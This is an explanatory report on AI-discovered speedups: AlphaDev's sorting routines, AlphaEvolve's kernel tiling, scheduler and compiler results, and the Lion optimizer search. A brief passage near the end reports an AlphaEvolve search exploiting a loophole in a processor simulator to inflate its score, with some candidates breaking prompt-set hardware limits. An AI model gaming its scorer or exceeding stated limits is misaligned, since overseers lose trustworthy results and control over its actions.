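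Program length closely tracks running time when there are no branches. In Mankowitz and colleagues' supplement, the correlation between the two is at least 0.98 for sorts of three to seven items. Length is a poor guide for routines that accept any number of items up to a maximum, since these have to branch on the input size. For the version that sorts up to five items, the correlation is −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster. AlphaDev therefore used measured running time instead of length for these routines. Timing every candidate would have been too slow, so part of its neural network learned to predict running times, and the system measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. The resulting routines ran 4% to 6% faster than the human benchmarks.

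### The copy that AlphaDev left out

The three-item routine saves one copy instruction. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) gives a readable version of the code, which works as follows for inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$.

1. Put $b$ and $c$ in order. Call the smaller one *low* and the larger one *high*.
2. Put $a$ and *high* in order. The larger is the largest of all three, so it is finished. Call the smaller one *mid*. The register that first held $a$, here called X, still holds it.
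3. Put *low* and *mid* in order, leaving the smaller in X.

The ordinary network begins step 3 by copying *mid* into X, then overwrites X with *low* if *low* is no larger than *mid*. AlphaDev's version leaves out the copy. If *low* is no larger than *mid*, the code overwrites X anyway. If *mid* is smaller than *low*, it is also smaller than *high*. Since *mid* is the smaller of $a$ and *high*, it must be $a$, which is already in X.

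With the inputs 3, 1, 2, X still holds 3 after step 2, while *mid* is 2. The ordinary code would copy the 2 into X, but the next instructions overwrite X with *low*, which is 1, so the copy is unnecessary. Mankowitz and colleagues call omitting it the swap move. In their notation, the smallest output can be computed as $\min(A,B)$ instead of $\min(A,B,C)$, because an earlier step guarantees $B\le C$.

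The first two columns of figures below come from the Nature paper. The last column shows how much the new C++ code reduced running time in the library's own benchmark, across three processors and three number types.

| Items | Human benchmark, instructions | AlphaDev, instructions | Time saved in libc++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 49–67% |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 57–75% |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 59–79% |

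### Why 70% became 1.7%

In *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, DeepMind's announcement, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) put the library's gains at up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 items. The 70% is a cut in time, so the short sorts run more than three times as fast. The supplement has the detailed timings, which are evidently per item, since no processor sorts 262,144 numbers in 61 billionths of a second. For 32-bit whole numbers on an Intel Skylake chip they are:

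| Items in the array | Old code, ns per item | New code, ns per item | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | 70.9% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.1% |
| 1,024 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 2.8% |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 1.0% |

For arrays of 16 or more items, the new routines save at most about one nanosecond per item. The total time per item still grows by roughly 3.7 nanoseconds each time the array doubles, because each doubling adds a round of splitting that the new routines don't speed up. This is another example of Amdahl's law. Many short slices also never reach the new routines. Justine describes libc++ as quicksort that hands smaller slices to these routines and to insertion sort, another simple method.

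The 1.7% is one of the better results for sorting 262,144 items. Across the nine combinations of processor and number type, results ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, averaging about 1% faster.

### How much of the gain was AlphaDev's?

Mankowitz and colleagues credit the library's improvement to the branch-free code and the swap move together, without separating their effects. Their figures help separate them. For four items, AlphaDev saved no instructions, yet the new library code was 57% to 75% faster, a bigger gain on every processor than for three items. In Justine's C translation of the patch, the four-item sort is just five ordinary compare-and-swap steps. The gain must therefore have come from replacing branching code with a branch-free sorting network, which programmers have long known how to write.

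In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) tested the three-item case more directly by timing AlphaDev's routine against several alternatives on random data, first alone and then inside two general sorting programs. One alternative was the best of several routines by Cassio Neri, whose criticism of AlphaDev is discussed below. All times are in milliseconds.

| Three-item routine | Alone | Inside quicksort | Inside mergesort |
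|---|---|---|---|
| Simple C++ with branches | 27.7 | 829 | 1,362 |
| Hand-written C++ swaps | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Best of Neri's | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| Best of Ullrich and Hack's | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |

The hand-written swaps have 18 instructions and AlphaDev's routine has 17, and they take about the same time when run alone. Nearly all of the improvement over the simple code comes from removing the branches. AlphaDev's routine beats the hand-written one by 1.6% inside mergesort, but there the compiler had compiled the hand-written code without conditional moves. These timings come from one AMD machine, so a difference of a percent or two between branch-free routines is weak evidence that one is faster.

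Removing one copy instruction makes so little difference because modern processors can usually copy between registers by relabelling them, without using an arithmetic unit. Ullrich and Hack point out that a copy still takes up space in the instruction cache and some decoding capacity. But the arrangement of the instructions affects speed far more than one copy does. They found all 5,602 of the shortest routines for sorting three items, which have the same number of instructions as AlphaDev's, and the slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest.

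DeepMind's engineers also put compiled speed ahead of instruction count when they prepared the library version. For five items, they used a routine with 43 instructions instead of the one with 42 because it led to more efficient C++. The library contains C++ code, so the compiler determines the final instructions. In March 2024, *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`* (Ashouri, 2024) proposed a change to these functions that would make the compiled three-item sort one copy instruction shorter. If that is right, the library's three-item sort had included an unnecessary copy for almost two years.

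The strongest point in AlphaDev's favour is that the library adopted its code. Gelmi (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, submitted the code in January 2022, and Klauser (2022) committed it that April, more than a year before the Nature paper. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, nobody had changed these routines for over a decade. Someone could have added an ordinary branch-free network in that time, but nobody did until this project.

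### Shorter routines and cheaper searches

Mankowitz and colleagues said they had proved by brute force that no program for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023) replied in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* with programs of 14 and 15 instructions. The 14-instruction program contains a loop. The 15-instruction one has no branches, but it uses other types of instruction and a small table in memory of where each number should go. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions and ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's in his tests. He doesn't claim it is original, since somebody had very likely written it before.

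Neri's short programs show that the claim is false as worded. It holds for programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves, which Ullrich and Hack presume is what DeepMind meant. Their exhaustive search confirmed the minimum for three items within that set. For four items, they proved that no routine is shorter than the known sorting network, so AlphaDev could not have done better than tie the human benchmark.

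Reinforcement learning was an expensive way to find these routines. Ullrich and Hack's search, which tries programs systematically and discards unpromising ones, ran on an ordinary computer:

| Items | Ullrich and Hack's search | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

In DeepMind's own comparison, a program that makes random edits to an existing sorting network also matched AlphaDev's instruction counts on these short routines, with less computation. The comparison isn't quite even, because AlphaDev started from an empty program, and the random editor failed when it had to do the same. Ullrich and Hack's search also relies on shortcuts designed for sorting. On the routines with branches, AlphaDev found faster code than the random editor did, even when the editor started from a good program.

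Changing the type of instruction or the whole method can bring larger gains than shortening the routine. Processors have vector instructions that return the smaller or larger of two numbers. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, an ordinary three-item network built from these took 5.29 milliseconds, compared with 5.80 for the best routine built from conditional moves. The differences are much bigger on long arrays. Google's vqsort, a library that applies sorting networks to many numbers at once, sorted 1,155 megabytes per second. On the same computer, Justine's own quicksort sorted 255 with the small routines and 275 without them, because insertion sort did the same work faster.

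The small routines may help more in simpler programs than in professional libraries, which had long had special code for sorting short pieces. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) added AlphaDev's three- to five-item routines to a textbook quicksort and measured a 1.5 times speedup over the original version on arrays of 10,000 items that were already in order.

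### Hashing and data formats

AlphaDev also worked on two other small routines. One decodes VarInt, a compact way of storing whole numbers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format. For single values, AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the human benchmark. The other is a hash function, which turns a piece of data into a number that a program can use to look it up quickly. Mankowitz and Michi report a 30% speedup for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and say Google released the new function in Abseil, its open-source C++ library. Their announcement is this report's only source for the 30% figure, because the Nature paper mentions hashing only as something AlphaDev could do in theory.

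The output test fits hashing slightly less well than sorting. A sort has one right answer, but a hash function only has to give different inputs different numbers as often as possible, so a new one may return different numbers from the old one and be just as good. The lookup should still return the same result.

### Any effect on AI training?

AlphaDev's sorting routines pass the output test more clearly than AlphaTensor's schemes, because sorting involves no rounding and the old and new code return identical arrays. The new code only saves a little time, so it is purely a computational speedup. The proportional gain shrinks as the arrays grow.

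Neither the Nature paper nor the announcement measures an effect on AI training. Mankowitz and Michi say that developers use the library in AI applications, but they give no figures. The routines run on CPUs, while the matrix multiplications that take up most of the computation in most training runs are done on GPUs and TPUs. Sorting could still be used to prepare training data. If a training run spent 1% of its time sorting long arrays with libc++, making those sorts 1.7% faster would shorten the run by about 0.02%.

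## How much training time did AlphaEvolve's kernels save?

AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%, according to Google DeepMind. The saving came from one matrix multiplication kernel, which ran 23% faster after AlphaEvolve changed how it splits the matrices into pieces. The kernel is internal to Google, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements. Google DeepMind gave no comparable figure for AlphaTensor or AlphaDev.

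### How AlphaEvolve edits a program

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change and writes a scoring function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers to maximise. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
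2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the engineer supplied, such as instructions, equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with edits, each of which quotes the lines to remove and gives the lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the scoring function on the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

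*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, compares this loop to natural selection, with the scoring function as the measure of fitness. Better programs become parents more often, but the database also preserves programs that work in different ways, because a search that only edits the current best program can get stuck.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many suggestions quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones. Many suggestions fail outright. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write decision rules for a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, and more than 65% of the candidates were invalid. That share fell to 13% when the language model left the numerical constants open and an ordinary tuning program filled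 them in, partly because one valid program then supplied many candidates. To save time, the scoring function can run easy tests first and drop any candidate that fails them.

FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this type, edited a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions, so it had to score each one within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve edits files of hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of suggestions. Novikov and colleagues say it can use around 100 compute-hours to score each one. The longer scoring time matters for kernels because the obvious way to score a kernel is to run it on its target chip.

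### Which parts of the loop matter

Novikov and colleagues tested the loop by removing one part at a time and running the rest on two mathematical problems. One was the search for matrix multiplication schemes, which had produced the 48-product scheme. The other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. They compared the following versions with the full system:

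- *No evolution.* The language model received the same initial program every time, so good edits could not build on each other.
- *No context.* The prompt contained no background on the problem.
- *Small model only.* Every suggestion came from a single small language model.
- *Narrow editing.* AlphaEvolve could change only the loss function of the search program and not the whole file.
- *No meta-prompts.* Normally the language model also writes and improves some of its own instructions. This version left that out.

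The AlphaEvolve paper reports that removing any of the tested components made the results significantly worse, averaged over three runs. For the kissing number problem, it tested only the versions without evolution and without context. It includes no such test on a kernel, so we don't know how much each component contributed to the 23% speedup.

Chen and colleagues' compiler experiments add some evidence on the value of stronger models. They asked AlphaEvolve for a rule about inlining, which means replacing a call to a function with a copy of that function's code. The rule was meant to make a large program run faster than it does with the LLVM compiler's standard rule. Starting from a rule that never inlines anything, Gemini 2.5 Pro got no closer than 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule. From the same start, the newer Gemini 3 Pro only matched LLVM's rule after about a week. It reached 0.61% faster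 only when it started from the best rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. Both the newer model and the better starting rule helped, but these seem to be single runs.

Outside teams have been able to check AlphaEvolve's general method, but not the kernel. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system, built on the same idea, that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

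### Tiling a matrix product

A chip's fast memory is too small to hold two large matrices and their product, so a kernel cuts them into rectangular tiles and works through the tiles in turn. One tile of the result is a sum of tile products:

$$C_{IJ}=\sum_K A_{IK}B_{KJ}$$

Here $A_{IK}$ is a tile instead of a single number. The kernel loads a tile of $A$ and a tile of $B$, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total and repeats with the next pair. This is the schoolbook method with its multiplications in a different order. Unlike Strassen's method, it doesn't reduce the number of multiplications.

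The size of the tiles determines how much data the chip has to move. Suppose the matrices are $n\times n$ and the tiles are squares of side $t$. There are $(n/t)^3$ tile products, and each one loads $2t^2$ numbers, so the kernel loads $2n^3/t$ numbers in all. Doubling the side of the tiles halves this traffic, but three tiles (one each from $A$, $B$ and $C$) then take up four times as much fast memory. For matrices of side 4,096 in a 16-bit format, the figures are:

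| Tile side | Numbers loaded | Fast memory for three tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,074 million | 0.1 MB |
| 256 | 537 million | 0.4 MB |
| 512 | 268 million | 1.6 MB |
| 1,024 | 134 million | 6.3 MB |

By this count the best tile is the biggest one that fits, but other things matter on a real chip. The unit that multiplies matrices works on blocks of a fixed size. If it takes 128 numbers at a time, a tile 300 wide needs three passes and uses only 78% of the unit's capacity. The operations before and after the kernel need fast memory too, and the compiler may fuse some of them into the kernel. Tiles also don't have to be square. Tiles of $A$, $B$ and $C$ have sizes $M\times N$, $N\times P$ and $M\times P$, so there are three numbers to choose, and the best choice depends on the shapes of the matrices.

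Google's engineers had two ways to choose $M$, $N$ and $P$. They could run an automatic search for each matrix shape, which interrupted research every time a shape changed. Or they could write a tiling heuristic by hand, a rule that computes the three values from the shapes. A good rule works for any shape, but writing one takes a detailed understanding of both the kernel and the chip.

### Timing candidates on real TPUs

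Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write the rule. They collected the matrix shapes that users ran the kernel on and split them in half. During the search, they scored each candidate by how fast the kernel ran with the candidate's tiles on the first half of the shapes. The kernel ran on real TPUs, so the score included hardware and compiler effects that a simplified model might miss.

They used the other half of the shapes to test the finished rule. Without such a test, AlphaEvolve could have produced something close to a lookup table, with ideal tiles for the shapes in the search and poor ones for all others. Both halves came from the same users, though, so the test covers new but similar shapes and doesn't show how the rule would perform on a much larger model or a new chip.

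The editable code only decided where to cut, and any set of cuts gives the same sum, up to rounding. No candidate could therefore make the kernel return a wrong answer, so the search needed no separate check of the mathematics. Novikov and colleagues describe the kernel as correct by construction.

The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the existing one, which experts had designed. Novikov and colleagues don't specify whether this average covers the held-out shapes, the shapes from the search or both. They also don't compare either rule with the best tiles a separate search for each shape could find, a stricter baseline that would show how much of the gain reflects a weak old rule. Google has put the new rule into production for training Gemini.

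### From 23% to 1%

By Amdahl's law, speeding up a kernel 1.23 times shortens the run by $p(1-1/1.23)$, or about $0.187p$, where $p$ is the kernel's share of the training time. Setting that equal to 1% gives

$$p=\frac{0.01}{0.187}\approx 0.053$$

so the kernel took about 5% of Gemini's training time. If "23%" instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the share is $0.01/0.23$, or about 4%. Rounding matters here as well, since a reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%.

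| Meaning of "23% faster" | Cut in kernel time | Kernel's share of training | Share if 1% is rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 18.7% | 5.3% | 2.7–8.0% |
| 23% less time | 23% | 4.3% | 2.2–6.5% |

The estimate also assumes that Gemini's training uses the same mix of shapes as the 23% average. If it spends most of its time on shapes that gained more or less, the share would be different.

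Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would save only around 5% of the training time, which was the kernel's original share. Each further speedup of the same size also saves less. If the 23% speedup means the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, it now takes about 4.4% of the shortened run, and a second 23% speedup would save about 0.8%.

A 1% saving takes one day off a 100-day run. This is small beside the gains claimed for new optimizers, but it recurs in every run that uses the kernel and doesn't risk the model's quality. Novikov and colleagues present it as a case of Gemini improving its own training, since Gemini models wrote the edits. They call the gains so far moderate and say that the feedback loop takes months. If a 1% saving were found every three months, training time would fall by about 4% over a year.

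Google has not published a larger figure since. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, published in December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated the 23% kernel speedup and the 1% cut in Gemini's training time. DeepMind's progress report of May 2026 gives no figure for Gemini's training time.

### The engineers' time

The search also saved engineers the work of writing the rule by hand, though Google's two accounts differ on how much. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve replaced several months of dedicated engineering with days of automated experiments. In the launch announcement, they put the earlier effort at weeks. Neither account gives a record of hours, so the safest reading is that the search was several times faster than the engineers.

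The engineering time saved may be worth more to Google than the 1% cut in training time. A good tiling depends on the chip, so engineers have to rework their kernels when a new TPU arrives. If that takes days instead of months, the new chip reaches full speed sooner.

### A faster attention kernel, for a finished model

AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, the operation a Transformer uses to relate each piece of its input to the others. Most Transformers compute it with a kernel called FlashAttention. Google's compiler, XLA, turns the FlashAttention code into a series of lower-level versions, and Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve edit those directly. Engineers rarely edit such code, because its format is meant for debugging and the compiler has already optimised it heavily.

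The edited kernel ran 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs ran 15% faster. The whole module must therefore have gained something between 15% and 32%. (The launch announcement says "up to" 32.5% for the kernel.)

This search needed more checking than the tiling search because an edit to low-level code can easily change its output. The scorer compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

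The gain is for inference (running a finished model) on one Transformer that Google runs at scale on GPUs. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for training. Faster inference could indirectly shorten some training, since reinforcement learning on language models has the model generate large amounts of text. But the GPU code for one model doesn't carry over to Gemini's training on TPUs.

### The scheduler

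Google's largest reported saving in computing power came from an early version of AlphaEvolve and has little to do with neural networks. Borg, the software that runs Google's data centres, assigns each incoming job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its processors are idle, those processors are stranded because no new job can use them.

AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job. Let $c$ be the fraction of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and $m$ the fraction of its free memory. The score is

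$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the machine with the highest score is preferred. The last two terms add up to at least 2 and reach 2 only when $c=m$, so the formula favours machines where the job uses processors and memory in equal proportion. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free has $c=m=0.5$ and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free has $c=0.5$ and $m=0.125$, and scores −4.875. The job goes to the first machine, which then has 2 processors and 8 GB free, enough for another job of the same size. The second machine would have had 56 GB free but only 2 processors to use it.

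Novikov and colleagues scored candidate formulas in a simulator of Google's data centres, using records of past workloads, and tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then rolled the formula out to all its data centres, and measurements confirmed the simulator's prediction. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources and had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

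The 0.7% applies to everything Google runs, so the total saving may well be larger than 1% of Gemini's training, though it doesn't make any single job faster. DeepMind also tried deep reinforcement learning for this problem but preferred AlphaEvolve's formula because it performed better and engineers can read and debug it.

### The TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve made a more limited contribution to Google's chips. Novikov and colleagues asked it to reduce the size and power use of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit without changing what the circuit computes. It removed unnecessary bits from the circuit's description in Verilog, a language engineers use to write hardware designs. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip.

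The software that turns Verilog into a physical layout had independently made the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been just as small and efficient without AlphaEvolve. The edit only moved the improvement earlier in the design. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this in the white paper, but the launch announcement doesn't mention it.

### What Google DeepMind claimed in 2026

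In a progress report of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure. These are the company's own claims, some with a research paper behind them and some without:

- *TPU design.* Google uses AlphaEvolve regularly in designing its next TPUs. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, says one circuit it proposed was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon. There is no figure for the gain, and it isn't clear whether this is the circuit from 2025.
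- *Databases.* AlphaEvolve improved the rules by which Spanner, Google's database, reorganises its stored data. This cut write amplification, the amount of data physically written for each unit a user asks to store, by 20%.
- *Cache policy.* In two days it found a better rule for what a processor should keep in its cache, the small store of data close to the processing cores. Such work had previously taken people months.
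- *Compilers.* It provided ideas for compiler rules that made software take up nearly 9% less storage.

The cache claim matches results in *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026). On recordings of real Google workloads, AlphaEvolve's cache policy let the processor complete 5.3% more instructions per cycle than the best earlier policy. On an older and much more heavily studied set of benchmark programs, the gain was 0.9% after 18 days. Both tests used a simulated processor, and AlphaEvolve started with the code of the best human-designed policy.

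The compiler claim is probably based on Chen and colleagues' work on inlining. Their evolved rule made a set of more than ten Google programs 8.79% smaller on average than LLVM's hand-written rule did. But Google already used a neural network for inlining that achieved 8.52%, so AlphaEvolve's rule gained about a quarter of a percentage point over it. The rule's advantage is that its 143 lines of ordinary code are easier to maintain than a neural network inside a compiler.

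Two further experiments by Chen and colleagues are closer to AI training because they involve XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU programs. One searched for a better way to choose among equivalent versions of a program and lowered the estimated cost by 7% compared with hand-written rules. The other divided a model's calculations among several TPUs about as well as the top entries in a public contest. Both scores come from cost estimates, not timed training runs, and the work on dividing models was not yet part of XLA.

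Some of Google's customers report faster training. Schrödinger, which makes drug discovery software, reports that its models of the forces between atoms train and run roughly four times as fast. The progress report doesn't explain what AlphaEvolve changed. Klarna, a payments company, reports doubling the training speed of one of its largest models and improving its quality, but that involved changing the network itself.

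### What the score allowed AlphaEvolve to find

The tiling rule passes the output test because the kernel computes the same product up to rounding. On the savings test, the speedup is purely computational, since each training step takes less time but the number of steps and the amount of data stay the same. With the old kernel, the same training would take about 1% longer on the same chips. The scale test is less of a concern than for an optimizer chosen on small networks, because the 1% is for Gemini itself. The saving may still differ on the next TPU or for a Gemini model with other matrix shapes.

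Other searches pass the output test only if the scorer enforces it. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes using AlphaEvolve to write GPU kernels for its Frontier supercomputer. These kernels mix high- and low-precision numbers, so a faster one could also be less accurate. The laboratory's system therefore checks each candidate against rules for numerical accuracy. The laboratory gives no speedup figure.

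Gupta and colleagues' search found a loophole in the processor simulator and exploited it to get a higher score. Some candidates also broke the hardware limits set in the prompt. The team then penalised long programs and checked the final designs by hand. Timing a kernel on a real TPU leaves less room for such loopholes because the test is almost the same as the actual use.

AlphaEvolve's search for a faster Gemini kernel also could not have discovered anything about learning. It could change only the tiles, and it scored each candidate by the kernel's running time, without using a loss, a gradient or a trained model. The same is true of its work on the scheduler, the attention kernel and the circuit. A search for a better learning rule has to score candidates by training networks and testing them, so each candidate requires a training run instead of a quick timing.

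## How was the Lion optimizer found, and what does it do?

Lion came out of a search at Google that started from AdamW and scored each candidate by training a small neural network with it. The search, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), ended with a six-line formula. Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the gradients only to decide whether a weight goes up or down. Lion and AdamW produce different updates from the same gradients, so Lion fails the output test by design. Unlike the matrix schemes, sorting routines and kernels, it changes the learning rule.

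### Searching through training programs

The search treats an optimizer as a short program called the train function. At each training step, the function receives the weights, their gradients, the learning rate and two stored numbers per weight. It returns the change to make to each weight and new values for the stored numbers. AdamW fits this form because it stores two running averages per weight. Candidates could store at most two numbers per weight, so none could need more memory than AdamW.

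Each line of the program applies one function to existing values and saves the result. The team allowed 45 common mathematical functions (43 according to their appendix), such as squares, sines, maximums and a function that blends two values in a given proportion. Programs could have any number of lines. The team also tried loops and conditional statements, but dropped them because they didn't improve the results.

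The search itself is a simple form of evolution:

1. Fill a population with 1,000 copies of AdamW.
2. Pick two programs at random and copy the better one.
3. Make one random change to the copy: insert a line, delete a line, or alter one input of a line, which can be a variable or a constant.
4. Check the copy without running it. If it contains an error, such as arrays of incompatible shapes, try another change. If it computes the same thing as an earlier program, reuse that program's score.
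5. Otherwise, score the copy by training a small network with it.
6. Add the copy to the population and remove the oldest program.

The check in step 4 saved most of the compute. By the end of a run, about 89% of new programs matched an earlier one, so a search that generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs trained networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. By then, about 70% of the lines in the programs had no effect on the output. The team let these lines accumulate on purpose, because each change affects only one line, and a useless line can become part of a useful combination later.

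The proxy tasks were tiny. One was to train a three-layer image classifier on a tenth of the ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64×64 pixels. The other was to train a two-layer language model with a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens. Each task took at most about 20 minutes on one TPU v2 chip, and the score was the network's performance on data it had not trained on.

One search used 100 chips for about 72 hours, or 300 chip-days. Because results varied a lot from run to run, the team ran five searches from AdamW, then another round starting from the best program found. The whole effort used about 3,000 chip-days, which implies around ten searches.

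Good optimizers are rare in this search space. The team also tested more than 2 million randomly generated programs on a proxy task that needed little compute, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. That comparison slightly favors the evolutionary search, which started from AdamW, while random search started from nothing. A fairer baseline used evolution to change only AdamW's constants. Evolving whole programs beat this baseline with a quarter of the compute, so the gain on the proxy tasks came from more than better settings.

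### Programs that win only on small tasks

A high score on a 20-minute proxy task may not carry over to the target tasks, which could be more than 10,000 times larger and take days of training on 512 TPU v4 chips. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore tested programs from the search on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. After a while, the proxy score kept rising while the score on the larger task fell. They call this meta-overfitting, because the optimizer had become fitted to quirks of the small training problems.

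Meta-overfitting began about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% of the way through another, and the second run produced an optimizer that did better on the larger task. Across 50 runs, about half overfitted early, and the runs that overfitted later tended to produce programs that worked better at scale.

The team chose among the programs with a funnel of increasingly large tasks. Programs with high proxy scores went on to a task ten times larger than the proxy, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one a hundred times larger. This tested scaling during the search, though at sizes well below those of the largest models people later trained with the winning program.

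### From 21 lines to six

The program that became Lion had 21 lines before its return statement. Software traced which lines affected the output and removed the others, leaving 12. People did most of the remaining simplification. In the table, $g$ is the gradient, $m$ is a temporary value and $v$ is the only stored number that the program really uses.

| Part of the 12-line program | What it does | What the team did |
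|---|---|---|
| Clip $g$, then take its arcsine | Caps the overall size of the gradient, then barely changes small numbers | Removed both, after seeing no loss of quality without them |
| $m=0.1g+0.9v$ | Blends the new gradient with the stored average | Kept |
| $m/\sqrt{m^2}$ | Gives +1 or −1 | Rewrote as $\text{sign}(m)$ |
| $v=-0.109g+1.109m$ | Updates the stored average | Merged into one ordinary running average |
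| $m=\cosh(\text{update})$ | Stores a number that the next step overwrites | Removed |
| Weight decay of 0.46, learning rate times 0.0002 | Sets the strength of decay and the step size | Kept the form, left the numbers to the user |

The program started as AdamW, in which $v$ averages the squared gradients. Random changes turned $v$ into an average of the gradients themselves, so Lion doesn't need to store a second number for each parameter.

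The line with 1.109 blends two values in a proportion above 100%, which undoes most of the previous blend. Substituting $m=0.1g+0.9v$ gives a new average of about $0.998v+0.002g$, since $0.9\times1.109\approx0.998$. Chen, Liang and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1 and used their product, 0.99, in Lion. That small change shortened the average from roughly the last 560 steps to the last 100. The published default is therefore partly a human choice, though the paper attributes it to the search.

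### How much of Lion did a machine find?

"AI-found" fits Lion less well than it fits AlphaTensor's schemes or AlphaEvolve's kernels, which neural networks proposed. The Lion search generated candidate programs through random changes, and the only neural networks involved were small ones trained with each candidate to score it. Program search of this kind is decades old, and researchers usually call its use in machine learning AutoML.

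People also shaped the result. They chose the starting point, the functions and the proxy tasks. They picked the winner from a group of survivors for its simplicity and low memory use as well as its scores, and they simplified it. Other survivors resembled AdaGrad and AdaBelief, two human-designed optimizers. Chen, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their search space favours methods similar to existing ones and lacks the functions needed for more elaborate optimizers.

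Still, nobody on the team designed the central idea, a fast blend inside the sign and a slow average outside it. Earlier searches for optimizers could not have found it, because they treated the momentum (the running average of gradients) as a fixed input. Liu, who works on the theory of optimizers at the University of Texas at Austin, recalls in the lecture slides *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer* that his group at first didn't believe Lion was a right algorithm and tried hard to find variants with a better theoretical basis. I think it's accurate to describe Lion as found by a machine and then edited by people.

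### The update, worked through for two weights

In the notation used above for Adam, Lion's three formulas are

$$c_t=0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t$$
$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\left(\text{sign}(c_t)+\lambda w_t\right)$$
$$m_t=0.99\,m_{t-1}+0.01\,g_t$$

Lion uses the blend $c_t$ only in the current step and stores only $m_t$. The sign is +1 or −1, and the term $\lambda w_t$ is weight decay, as in AdamW.

Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.001 and 1 at the first step, and the gradients then change sign and halve, to −0.0005 and −0.5. Gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.1, one of the typical values that *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (Altinel, 2025) lists. Adam uses its default of 0.001, and Lion uses 0.0001 because it often needs about a tenth of Adam's rate. The table shows how far each weight moves without weight decay.

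| | Step 1, small gradient | Step 1, large gradient | Step 2, small gradient | Step 2, large gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −0.0001 | −0.1 | +0.00005 | +0.05 |
| Adam | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.00027 | −0.00027 |
| Lion | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | +0.0001 | +0.0001 |

Gradient descent moves the second weight a thousand times further than the first. Adam and Lion both remove that difference, and their first steps differ only in learning rate.

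Adam and Lion differ at the second step. Adam's average still points in the original direction, but the reversed gradients have weakened it, so both weights keep moving the same way by about a quarter of the earlier distance. For the large gradient, Lion's stored average after one step is $0.01\times1=0.01$, and the blend is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times(-0.5)=-0.041$. The blend is negative, so the weight goes back up by a full step. Lion reverses this easily only at the start, when its average is still small. Later, a gradient in the opposite direction has to be more than nine times as large as the stored average to reverse the move at once.

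### The human-designed relative, signSGD

People had used the sign of the gradient long before Lion. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) traces the idea to Rprop, a method from 1993 that also gives each weight its own adjustable step size. The plain version, signSGD, is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\text{sign}(g_t)$$

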